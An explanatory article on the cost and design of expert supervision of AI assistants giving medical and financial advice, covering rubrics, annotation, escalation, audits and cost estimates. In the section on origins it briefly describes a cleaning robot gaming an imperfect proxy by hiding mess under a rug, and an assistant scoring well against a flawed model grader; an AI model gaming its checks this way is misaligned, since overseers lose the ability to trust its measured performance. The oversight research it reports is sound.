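# Cost-effective expert supervision of AI assistants giving medical and financial advice

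## What does it mean for an expert to supervise an AI assistant's advice?

AI assistants are chat programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large collections of it. By early 2026, more than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026). Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that more than 5% of all messages to ChatGPT were about health care. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a finding that 63% of Americans consider AI health information at least somewhat reliable.

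Doctors do check some of this advice. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the company counts more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. If each of the 40 million daily users asks one question, the panel's whole output to date equals less than 2% of a single day's questions. (These figures are for health only.)

Expert supervision means that qualified professionals use their judgement to shape, test or correct an AI assistant's advice. These experts are doctors or pharmacists in medicine and qualified advisers in finance. Their time is expensive and they cannot read everything the assistant writes, so someone has to decide where in the process they should act.

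Two ordinary questions illustrate the options for supervision: "May I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" and "Should I move my pension into cash?"

Neither question has a safe one-line answer. Ibuprofen is an NSAID (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug). *Keeping Kidneys Safe*, guidance from the US government health institute NIDDK, warns that NSAIDs can cause sudden kidney injury in someone who is dehydrated or has low blood pressure. It urges caution for people taking ACE inhibitors or ARBs, two families of blood-pressure drug whose generic names end in -pril and -sartan. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines* calls the combination of an NSAID, one of these drugs and a diuretic (water tablet) a "triple whammy". The ibuprofen answer therefore depends on which tablets the person takes, and the pension answer depends on their age, debts, other income and when they will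 need the money.

### Where an expert can act

An expert can write down what a good answer looks like before the assistant has answered anyone. The expert can do this as general principles, and a set of written principles used to train a model is called a constitution. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a study of whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a constitution for a financial adviser with the rule that it must never give personalised advice on incomplete information, even when the client insists. An assistant that follows this rule would ask the pension saver several questions before recommending anything. In principle-based training, another model usually judges draft answers against the constitution, instead of a human labelling each one.

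A rubric, which is more specific, lists criteria for scoring an answer to one question or one type of question. OpenAI's physician advisers write rubrics as well as realistic health scenarios, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might require the answer to establish which tablets the person takes and to mention water tablets. The pharmacist could add two points from Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?*: that someone who must take ibuprofen should take the lowest dose for the shortest time, and that warning signs include passing less urine and swollen ankles.

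*ShiJianBench* (2026) sets out a rubric for investment advice with a compliance gate, which an answer fails if it promises guaranteed returns, pressures the client or invents product facts. The rubric then gives zero, one or two points for accuracy and penalises generic advice that ignores the client's portfolio or appetite for risk. A model grader, an AI model that scores another model's answers, applies the rubric. An expert can write a rubric for a model grader once, and the grader can apply it to any number of answers, though not necessarily as the expert would.

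Experts can also supervise through annotation, in which a qualified professional records a judgement of an AI answer that a developer can use to train or test a system. In training, a doctor might read several draft replies about ibuprofen and mark down the one that never asks about the tablets. The developer then adjusts the model so that such replies become rarer. OpenAI's physicians look for missing context, too much confidence and places where the answer should have sent the person to a doctor. In testing, the doctor judges replies in much the same way, but the developer uses the judgements to score the model without changing it.

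*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) used 3,800 clinical questions, each with five machine-written answers. Nine physicians each rated the answers to 1,000 questions, so most questions had two raters, and a tenth physician rated any answer on which the two disagreed. All ten rated the answers to the same 200 questions without discussing them. Those shared ratings can be used to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent experts give the same judgement of the same answer, beyond what would be expected by chance.

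Once the assistant has real users, an expert can do pre-release review, checking each answer before it is sent. For example, a pharmacist reads the draft ibuprofen reply and corrects any mistakes. This gives every user a human check, but it takes expert time for each answer. The check is also less reliable than it looks if the pharmacist has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

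Escalation needs fewer experts because the system refers only some cases to a human and answers the rest itself. Pharmacies already work this way. In a training scene from CHSS's *Heart Education Awareness Resource and Training through eLearning (HEARTe)*, a customer called Evelyn, who takes ramipril and amlodipine for her blood pressure, asks for strong ibuprofen for her sore knees. The assistant at the counter checks with the pharmacist, who tells Evelyn that she cannot take it. Escalation fails when the system does not identify a case that needs an expert. If a pension chatbot does not detect that a client's debts change the answer, it will not escalate the case, and no expert will see it.

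The remaining option is retrospective review, in which an expert checks an answer or decision after it has taken effect. In a sampled audit, the expert reviews a random sample of cases and uses it to estimate the error rate in the rest. For example, an adviser who reads 500 randomly chosen pension conversations from last month can estimate how many went wrong across the whole month. Reading 500 complaints would not allow this, because complaints are not a random sample. The audit may come too late for the savers in the sample, but it can limit how long a fault goes on.

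### Why lay raters cannot do the work

Laypeople are cheaper to hire than doctors, and users will often rate answers for free, but they cannot see the errors that matter most. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answer 150 questions from an online health platform. Four physicians rated 44% of the answers as low-accuracy. Lay participants then judged a selection of answers without knowing the source. They called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, close to the 81% for doctors' answers, and said they would be about as likely to follow either. They correctly guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written an answer about half the time.

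GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the participants were only imagining themselves as patients. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but there is no reason to think the remaining ones are easier for a layman to spot, and they may well be harder.

Omissions are the hardest flaws for a reader to spot, because an answer can be fluent, friendly and true in every sentence, and the reader would have to know what is missing. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives examples in the grading scheme that fifteen physicians applied to four chatbots. In one, an alcoholic asks how to quit drinking, and the answer doesn't mention that withdrawal can be physically dangerous. In another, a parent asks about a child's fever, and the answer doesn't say that a feverish infant under three months needs emergency care.

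The evidence on lay judgement in finance comes from human advisers, not AI, but it supports the same conclusion. In 2012 Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, published a review of 64 pieces of retirement advice given to real consumers. Its analysts, guided by a panel of twelve experts, graded 39% of the advice poor and only two examples good. Yet 86% of the clients rated the advice as good quality and about 81% trusted it "a lot", according to InvestSMART. Research for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) likewise found that people with an adviser tend to accept recommendations with little checking and rely on intuition. People also don't reliably know when they need help. Dick and Harvey found that savers who understood pensions were more inclined to seek advice, while those who only thought they did were less inclined.

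Knowing that an answer came from an AI can bias even an expert's rating. Shekar and colleagues also asked physicians to compare the AI answers with the doctors' answers. Physicians who did not know the source rated the two about equally, while those who did know gave the AI answers lower ratings. A developer who wants fair ratings therefore has to hide the source from the expert.

### What counts as a right answer

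An expert's judgement is most useful where independent evidence can confirm it, as is often the case in medicine. The ibuprofen answer rests on published guidance, which is based on outcomes that researchers can count. I.M. Matters (2013) reported on a study of people taking blood-pressure drugs, 2,215 of whom developed kidney injury serious enough for hospital admission or dialysis. Those who combined an NSAID with a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor or ARB had 1.31 times the rate of kidney injury, and 1.82 times in the first 30 days. After 90 days the extra risk had disappeared. A bad answer to this question can therefore cause harm within weeks, and that harm shows up in hospital records.

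However, the same study found no raised rate when people added an NSAID to just one of the other drug types. Evelyn takes ramipril, an ACE inhibitor, and no diuretic. The pharmacist in the training scene refuses her outright, but Patient.info allows for a low dose for a short time with a doctor's involvement, so two competent graders could mark the same answer differently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, a large set of test conversations about health, and treats that disagreement as a limit on what any grader can achieve.

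An expert has much less to check the pension answer against. Cash protects a saver who retires next year from a fall in the market but exposes a 35-year-old to decades of inflation, so the same advice can be sound for one and very harmful for the other. *One Size Fits None* (2026) explains that an adviser has to assess both the client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which depends on their resources, time horizon and need for ready money. The language models in that study tended to base their recommendations mainly on a single client characteristic.

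Following the client's wishes doesn't guarantee suitable advice either. Research for the UK's Department for Work and Pensions cites a finding that people who withdrew their whole pension pot moved over half of those pots into other savings or investments, sometimes because they mistrusted pensions. An assistant that simply agreed with such a saver might give unsuitable advice.

The results of financial advice come too late and are an unreliable guide to its quality, because a client can profit from bad advice or lose money on good advice for years. Financial experts therefore mostly grade the adviser's work as it stood when the advice was given. ASIC's analysts found that some advisers had not properly investigated the client's circumstances, and that in about 44% of the advice documents the adviser had not considered how long the client's money would last. An expert can spot that omission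 before the client retires, but needs to know the client's circumstances. If a chatbot never asked about them, an expert reading the transcript can tell that the process was poor but not whether the advice was right.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were concerned about scarce expert judgement before people asked chatbots for medical advice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, named the problem scalable oversight and illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The ideal measure of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so designers use signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can satisfy these by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposed combining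 a few careful judgements with frequent use of an imperfect proxy. In one version, the system sees its true score on only a small share of its attempts, perhaps a random 10%. In another, it requests scores for the attempts it would learn most from.

A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), adds that some outputs are hard to judge however much is spent on supervision. A cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson is a warning about relying on proxies. Raji and Dobbe (2024) report in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that a Texas cancer centre invested $62 million in it over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system drew on guidelines and journal articles instead. When the programme closed, no physician had been confident enough to use it on actual patients.

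Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the problem to health advice in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She argued that GPT-3 contained a vast amount of information about illnesses and remedies, but by default imitated a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. She asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get that advice from it, and how they could tell that they had succeeded. She proposed "sandwiching" the model between these people and experts with more knowledge than the model. The less knowledgeable group tries to bring the model up to the experts' standard without the experts' help.

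*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an experimental design in which experts appear only at the end, to judge the result. The paper also used medical advice as an illustration, but its actual experiment was simpler. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. On exam questions from many subjects, participants scored 57% alone, the model scored at best 66%, and participants working with the model scored 75%. The estimate for experts was 90%. Access to the model also raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, but the group answers with the highest possible confidence were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues said the results were too weak to justify using the method where the stakes are high.

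These models are several generations old, so their scores don't show how well present systems perform. Sandwiching also had a more ambitious aim than most supervision of medical or financial advice today, since it was meant to lead to methods that need no experts.

### Making a system better and showing that it is good enough

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats expensive judgements mainly as something to train on. In sandwiching, experts check afterwards whether the training worked. The same set of judgements seldom works well for both training and evaluation.

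A developer who wants to improve an assistant looks for the cases it will learn the most from. For the ibuprofen question, this means collecting far more rare and dangerous drug combinations than users would ever ask about. A few wrong labels among thousands do limited harm, and a cheap approximation is worth using if it improves the answers.

Assurance is evidence strong enough to justify relying on a system for a stated use at a stated level of risk. Somebody has to specify the use (adults asking about over-the-counter painkillers, for instance) and how many harmful answers in 10,000 would be acceptable. The evidence has to come from questions like the ones users ask, and from cases the developer has not trained on, because a score is weak evidence once a system has been optimised to achieve it. The collection of dangerous combinations may be useful in training, but it would give the wrong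 error rate. So a large number of expert reviews, such as OpenAI's 700,000, is not in itself a measure of safety.

A shortcut that is tolerable in training may be unacceptable in final testing. Suppose a developer trains the assistant using a model grader that fails to account for water tablets. The assistant may acquire the same gap, but pharmacists who test it later have a fair chance of finding it. If the developer also uses that grader for the final test, the assistant will get a good score and keep giving the wrong answer.

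## What does one expert judgement cost?

A pharmacist who spends six minutes on a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen, at $150 an hour, costs the developer $15. However, a developer rarely wants one opinion on one answer. It needs enough answers to train or test on, several experts to read each of them, and someone to settle the disagreements. The cost of a round of expert annotation is therefore:

*Total = (answers × raters per answer × hours per judgement × hourly rate) + (disputed answers × hours per dispute × adjudicator's hourly rate) + fixed costs*

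The developer chooses how many answers to have rated and how many experts rate each one. Using one rater per answer is cheapest, but the developer cannot tell a widely shared judgement from one that half the profession would reject. A second rater can reveal disagreement, and a third can often break the tie.

The time per judgement includes writing as well as reading. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who grades answers through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers. Mercor's experts write the rubric after consulting others in their field. When Chiao finds an answer misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she also writes a better one.

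The developer needs a rule for when to ask for adjudication, in which a further expert settles a disagreement. For *FinMTM*, a set of test questions about financial charts and documents, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators with finance expertise score each of 120 conversations. They used the majority score or a rounded average, and sent a conversation to adjudication only if the scores varied by more than two points. A tolerant rule like this saves money, but averaging the scores hides smaller disagreements.

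Fixed costs, such as recruiting, guidelines and quality checks, change little with the number of answers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor pays a $250 bonus for referring a new recruit, interviews applicants by AI and makes contractors install time-tracking software. Mercor says some contractors have used AI to critique the AI, which means a developer can pay expert rates for a chatbot's judgement. The software is partly meant to prevent this.

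### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants three experts to rate each of 5,000 answers. (All the inputs here are illustrative.) At six minutes each, the 15,000 judgements take 1,500 hours, and at $150 an hour they cost $225,000. If the raters disagree on a fifth of the answers, an adjudicator has 1,000 disputes to settle. At ten minutes per dispute and $200 an hour, adjudication adds about $33,000. The total before fixed costs is about $258,000, or $52 per answer.

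The table shows what happens when one input doubles and the others stay the same.

| Input | From | To | New total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,000 | 10,000 | $517,000 | 100% |
| Raters per answer | 3 | 6 | $483,000 | 87% |
| Minutes per judgement | 6 | 12 | $483,000 | 87% |
| Hourly rate | $150 | $300 | $483,000 | 87% |
| Share of answers in dispute | 20% | 40% | $292,000 | 13% |

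Adjudication is a small part of the cost, even if experts disagree often. The other four inputs are the number of answers, raters per answer, time per answer and rate of pay. They multiply together, so doubling any of them has a similar effect, and the ones that vary most in practice affect the cost most. Few developers would pay for more than a handful of raters per answer, and nobody can read an answer carefully in a few seconds. Pay can vary tenfold between doctors. The number of answers varies most, from a few hundred in an academic study to the 700,000 that OpenAI's physicians have reviewed.

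### What experts earn

Mercor's job listing *Medical Expert* offers US doctors with at least two years of clinical practice $130 to $180 an hour to develop and evaluate medical AI. Its *Primary Care Medical Doctor* listing offers $100 to $130 an hour to annotate and audit clinical records. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $180 for finance experts. The $150 in the worked example is therefore ordinary for a doctor and towards the top of the range for a finance expert.

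These are advertised rates, and actual earnings may be lower. Mercor's stated average across all its fields was $86 an hour in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and $111 later in the year (Dagens PS). The average covers lawyers and poets as well as doctors, so the increase may partly reflect a change in the mix of work. But Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, and a shortage like that tends to raise pay.

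Some doctors cost much less. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through the freelance site Upwork at $25 an hour, in line with the rate the physicians had suggested. All six had 3 to 15 years of experience caring for patients. The researchers checked credentials as well as they could, but acknowledged that some might be outdated, overstated or false. They also ran two pilot studies to judge the candidates' expertise, so a low hourly rate can come with higher fixed costs.

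A developer that hires through an agency pays more than the expert receives. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that contractors' pay makes up 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If that average holds for medical work, an expert who earns $150 an hour costs the developer $214–$250 an hour. The worked example would then cost $369,000–$431,000.

A single hourly rate is a simplification, since a kidney specialist may charge more than a pharmacist and may be needed for only a few questions. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (Wu, Moraffah and colleagues, 2025) gives each pairing of a question *q* with an expert *e* its own cost, *c(q, e)*, and requires the sum of these costs to stay within the budget. In its drug-research example, one specialist costs $7 for a question and another $4. Under this version of the formula, a developer can overspend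 by sending easy questions to expensive experts.

### How long a judgement takes

Bologna and colleagues timed physicians as they rated 300 answers to real patients' questions. Doctors had written a third of the answers and two language models the rest, with a target of no more than 270 words. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. Rating an answer as a whole took 239 seconds on average, while rating up to six of its sentences one by one took 460 seconds.

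These physicians earned $25 an hour, so judging an answer cost $1.66 as a whole and $3.19 sentence by sentence. At the $130 to $180 an hour in Mercor's listing, the same work would cost about $9 to $12 for a whole answer and $17 to $23 sentence by sentence.

With the extra minutes, inter-rater agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was low with either method. Experts would use that judgement to catch a missing warning about water tablets, so a developer can't count on getting reliable judgements of omissions just by paying for more time.

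Writing an answer takes much longer than judging one. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, at about two hours per question. Each answer therefore cost about $200, more than thirteen times the cost of a judgement in the worked example. The published sample question was about genetics, not medical advice. A developer that pays doctors to write model answers should expect to get far fewer answers than judgements for the same money.

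### What the large test sets consumed

For the large test sets, experts wrote questions and rubrics as well as judging answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries on the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Much of this is a one-off cost because a model grader does the scoring, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

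The successor, HealthBench Professional, tests how well AI systems help clinicians with their own work. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates and that 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. One physician wrote the conversation and rubric for each task, a second reviewed them, and a third resolved anything ambiguous. A physician in a relevant specialty also answered each task, without a time limit, for comparison with the AI systems.

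The number of tasks in a finished set can therefore be a poor guide to its cost. Assuming a physician spends ten minutes on each task and charges $150 an hour, having three physicians review each of the 525 finished tasks would have cost about $39,000. Having just one review each of the 15,079 candidates would have cost about $377,000, or $718 per task kept. OpenAI included more of the hard cases to make the test difficult, and someone had to look through the easier ones to find them.

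The closest equivalent in finance is *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI. *PRBench* recruited 182 professionals to write 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in total. The finance contributors needed a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Each finance rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, with weights from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. An independent expert then checked the criteria one by one and agreed with 93.9% of them.

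PRBench is less relevant to ordinary savers than its size suggests. About 74% of its finance questions are written from an expert user's point of view, and one sample task is about how to keep a liquidity ratio above the regulatory minimum during a market shock. A developer whose users ask whether to move a pension into cash would have to pay for many more questions like theirs.

FinMTM is the only one of these sets with published working hours. Zhang and colleagues report about 600 hours of human work for 11,133 items, by a team of ten junior annotators and five experts (although they later list eight experts). That averages just over three minutes per item, but it understates the time spent on each item people reviewed. For most types of question, three AI models screened the items first, and annotators reviewed only those on which the models disagreed. If the models had cleared two-thirds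 of all items, people would have spent nearly ten minutes on each of the others. The questions also concern charts and company reports, so even an accurate timing would not show how long an adviser needs to judge whether a recommendation suits a particular client.

None of these accounts includes the amount spent. Akyürek and colleagues report neither the pay nor the hours for PRBench, so another developer can't use it to plan a budget. At the advertised $60 to $180 an hour, its 600 finance tasks would have cost between $72,000 and $216,000 if each took two hours of expert time, and three times as much if each took six.

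OpenAI also gives no cost for its 700,000 reviewed answers. If one physician spent four minutes on each answer, the reviews would have taken about 46,500 hours and cost between $6 million and $8.4 million at the rates in Mercor's listing. The actual cost could be several times higher or lower, depending on where the physicians live and how long the answers were.

### Checking every answer

A large company can afford expert review before a launch. Doctors tested 6,924 conversations before OpenAI released its version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. At four minutes per conversation, the testing would have taken about 460 hours and cost $60,000 to $83,000 at the same rates.

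Reviewing every answer before release, by contrast, is a daily expense. If an assistant gives a million answers a day and an expert spends three minutes on each, the work takes 50,000 expert hours a day. That requires 6,250 people working eight-hour shifts, plus more to cover weekends and holidays. At $150 an hour, it costs $7.5 million a day, or about $2.7 billion a year. By comparison, Mercor pays its experts across all fields a total of a little over $4 million a day, according to Dagens PS.

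These assumptions keep the cost estimate low. Only one expert reads each answer, nobody adjudicates, and three minutes is less than the physicians in *CQA-EVAL* needed for a short answer. A million is also a small number of health answers. If each of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users received one answer, reviewing those answers would take two million hours a day.

Expert judgements cost only slightly less in finance. At $60 to $180 an hour, a three-minute check by an adviser costs $3 to $9. But three minutes is hardly enough to understand a client's debts, income and plans. If the adviser needed half an hour, each check would cost $30 to $90.

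Cheaper experts would not solve the problem. At Upwork's $25 an hour, judging a million answers a day would still cost $1.25 million daily, and the developer would have to find 50,000 hours of qualified time daily.

### Costs outside the formula

A doctor who spends an hour checking a chatbot could have spent it with patients, and 50,000 hours is enough for 200,000 fifteen-minute appointments. Not all of those hours would be taken from clinical work. Fortune reports that some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. A doctor who grades answers in the evening may give up only leisure, but one who grades full time leaves clinical work that someone else has to do. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who works for Mercor, told Fast Company that the hourly pay matches his medical salary. At equal pay, grading can compete directly with clinical work for the time of a doctor in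 his position.

Pre-release review also makes users wait, often for longer than the three minutes of reading, because questions don't arrive evenly. If there are just enough reviewers for average demand and questions arrive at twice the average rate for an hour, someone who asks at the end of that hour will wait another hour for a reply. That delay matters little to most people asking about their pension, but the parent of a feverish two-month-old can't wait that long. Extra reviewers would shorten the queue, but the developer would also have to pay them through the quiet hours.

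Liability can also raise the cost of a judgement. A pharmacist who grades a test answer is not advising anyone, but one who approves a reply to a real patient may be liable if it causes harm, and could reasonably ask for insurance and higher pay. If one approved answer in 100,000 led to a claim of $500,000, liability would add $5 to the cost of each answer, compared with $7.50 for three minutes of a doctor's time. (Both the claim rate and the amount are invented.) The risk lasts longer in finance, because a saver may not discover the damage from a bad pension decision until retirement.

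## How can expert annotation be made cheaper?

Halving the number of expert judgements, the time each one takes or the hourly rate cuts the cost of annotation almost in half. Researchers have tried asking experts quicker questions, showing them fewer cases, giving easier work to cheaper experts, and replacing some expert labels with a larger number of cheap ones. (A label is the verdict attached to an item, such as "safe" or "unsafe".)

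### Asking quicker questions

Health evaluations often use a Likert scale, on which a rater scores a broad quality such as completeness, for example from 1 to 5. Two pharmacists can agree that an ibuprofen answer fails to mention water tablets and still differ over whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a method from Google that splits each broad question into narrow yes-or-no questions. For the ibuprofen answer, one might be "Does it ask which blood-pressure tablets the person takes?"

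The full list of items was too long for human raters, so Google's team used its Gemini model to classify each item as relevant or not, based on the user's question and the answer. Raters saw only the items classified as relevant. Google calls the result an Adaptive Precise Boolean rubric.

The team tested these rubrics on metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The shortened lists cut evaluation time by more than half for both experts and non-experts, and raters agreed with one another more than they did on the Likert scale. The baseline for the time saving is unclear, because the text of Google's account seems to compare the short list with the full list of yes/no items, but according to a chart caption the short list took about half as long as the Likert scale. If a pharmacist's time per judgement fell from six minutes to three, the cost would fall from $15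 to $7.50.

The team also tested whether the rubrics could detect a worse answer. For each of 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model wrote one answer using the person's full health data and another with key measurements withheld. An automated grader using the yes/no items reliably scored the second answer lower. With the Likert scale, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

A yes/no item cannot record that a warning is present but buried in the last line, and Metwally and McDuff accept that a graded scale is sometimes more useful. The relevance filter is a bigger concern for safety. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro and matched the majority view of three medical experts 77% of the time, though a current model may do better. Google found that the filter's mistakes barely affected the scores or the agreement between raters. But if the filter drops the item about water tablets, no rater is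 asked about them, and all of them can agree on a good score. The filter also reads the answer, so an answer that never mentions other medicines might make that item look irrelevant. A developer could reduce the risk by having a pharmacist choose a few safety items that the filter can't remove.

Google says the method could work in other fields, but tested it only in health. The method would suit some checks on pension advice, such as whether the assistant asked when the client will need the money. It is harder to use yes/no items to judge whether the recommendation fits the client's whole situation.

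Experts can also rate less of each answer. Bologna and colleagues found that physicians took nearly twice as long to rate up to six sentences as to rate a whole answer. They then examined using only three sentences, which took about as long as rating the whole answer. The results correlated strongly with those from six sentences (above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). Rating three sentences therefore saves no money compared with rating the whole answer, but it gives better agreement on correctness.

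That gain did not extend to relevance, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the sentences around it. Agreement on whether an answer communicates risks was 0.24 for whole answers and 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings, so they drew no firm conclusion. They recommend rating sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance. For missing warnings, they suggest that future studies try risk checklists, which would closely resemble Google's yes/no items.

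Rating answers sentence by sentence may also correct a bias towards long answers. In the study, the doctors' answers were shorter than the models'. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated each answer as a whole and 0.99 when they rated each sentence, while GPT-4's rose only from 0.92 to 0.98. The researchers suspect that physicians had mistaken length for quality.

The disadvantage is that nobody rates the remaining sentences. If an eight-sentence answer contains one dangerous sentence, an expert who rates three at random has only a three-in-eight chance of rating the dangerous one. This matters less over hundreds of answers, so a developer can use the method to compare two assistants, but it is not a safe way to approve an individual answer.

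### Sending experts only the doubtful cases

More money can be saved if models do a first pass and experts review only what looks doubtful. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik et al., 2025) applies this method to MedCalc-Bench, a test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical score. GPT-4 had helped produce the official answers, and the researchers wanted to know how many were wrong.

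The researchers began with an automated audit of 1,047 official answers. For each item, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, read the notes, the official answer and a record of how that answer had been derived, and repeated this five times in total. An answer counted as a likely error if at least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful problem. The audit flagged 27% of the answers. A physician checked seven of these and agreed that all seven were faulty, so the researchers investigated further.

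Gemini then calculated each score from scratch, again five times, without seeing the official answer. The runs agreed well enough to produce a new answer for 887 items. For 286 of them, Gemini either gave a score that differed from the official one by more than 5% or answered that the notes didn't contain enough information.

Physicians did little work until this point, when three of them calculated the scores for 50 of the contested items, with one physician per item. Their scores matched the new answer for 37 items and the official answer for 10.

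Physicians therefore handled less than 5% of the test set, yet correcting the faulty answers raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, one on the official answers and one on the new ones. Late in training, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 52% on the 50 items that physicians had calculated, compared with 38% for the copy trained on the official answers.

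However, no physician calculated any of the 601 scores on which the new and official answers agreed, or the 160 for which Gemini's runs produced no firm answer. The researchers call those 160 the hard cases, but their estimate of error across the whole test set assumes that the new and official answers agree on all 761. That cannot be true of the 160, which have no new answer. Recalculating a medical score, which has a published formula, is also easier than checking advice about ibuprofen or a pension.

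*MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to 164,000 YouTube videos, looking for eight myths about opioid addiction, such as the claim that treating it with medication merely replaces one drug with another. A small, cheap model judged each video from its text. It escalated a case if its confidence was low or if its verdict was of a type on which it had performed badly in earlier tests. The system escalated only 5.4% of its 1.3 million judgements.

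Those cases went to OpenAI's GPT-4o, not to human experts. Six clinical researchers labelled 310 videos, which the team used for testing. Against those labels, the system scored between 0.68 and 0.86, depending on the myth, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores may be too high, because the team also used them to choose the final version of each small model.

Jung and colleagues estimate that the system cost $1,282, compared with $59,517 for experts, a saving of 98%. The expert figure assumes 8,209 hours at $7.25, the US federal minimum wage, which they describe as a lower bound. At the $130 to $180 an hour that Mercor advertises for doctors, the same hours would cost $1.07 million to $1.48 million, so the saving would be larger. But the $1,282 excludes the clinicians' test labels. At three minutes per video and $150 an hour, having one expert label the 310 videos would cost about $2,300,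 more than the reported cost of the whole system.

*TRAE* (Lee and Kim, 2026) is the nearest example in finance, although it involves sorting sentences, not giving advice. Three models from different developers classified sentences from company sustainability reports as environmental, social, governance or irrelevant. If all three chose the same label with at least 90% confidence, that label was used. Otherwise, an expert in sustainability reporting decided. At this threshold, 49% of the 18,270 training sentences went to experts. Lowering the threshold to 70% reduced that share to 12.7%.

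According to Lee and Kim, labelling everything by hand would take seven to eight weeks and cost $511, and their method reduced this to $237 at the higher threshold and $81 at the lower. They based these costs on general annotators' wages, not experts' fees. If the weeks were full-time, $511 is less than $2 an hour. At the $60 to $180 an hour that Mercor advertises for finance experts, labelling everything would cost roughly $17,000 to $58,000, and the three weeks of work left at the higher threshold would cost roughly $7,000 to $22,000. The percentage saved is similar, but a developer hiring experts would need to budget far more than $237.

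### When the models agree and are wrong

Triage of this kind assumes that errors lie where models disagree or have low confidence. Lee and Kim also ran their models on 6,000 Korean sentences that experts had already labelled without a model's help, which allows a test of this assumption. Each model differed from the experts on about 20% of sentences. The figure was 13% where all three models agreed, and 5% where they agreed with at least 90% confidence. Agreement therefore makes a label more likely to match the experts' label, but it doesn't prove that the label is right.

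The important number for safety is how many errors never reach an expert. The table gives estimates calculated from the published percentages. An error is a label the models give when working alone that differs from the experts' label.

| Confidence threshold | Sentences sent to experts | Errors among those sentences | Errors no expert would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,500 (58%) | about 906 | about 134 (13% of errors) |
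| 70% | 846 (14%) | about 321 | about 739 (70% of errors) |

At the higher threshold, experts would see most of the errors but would have to do more than half of the work. The lower threshold saves far more expert time but leaves 70% of the errors in sentences that no expert would read. Some of these may be harmless differences of convention, such as whether a vague statement of company vision counts as governance, but a missed drug interaction would be more serious.

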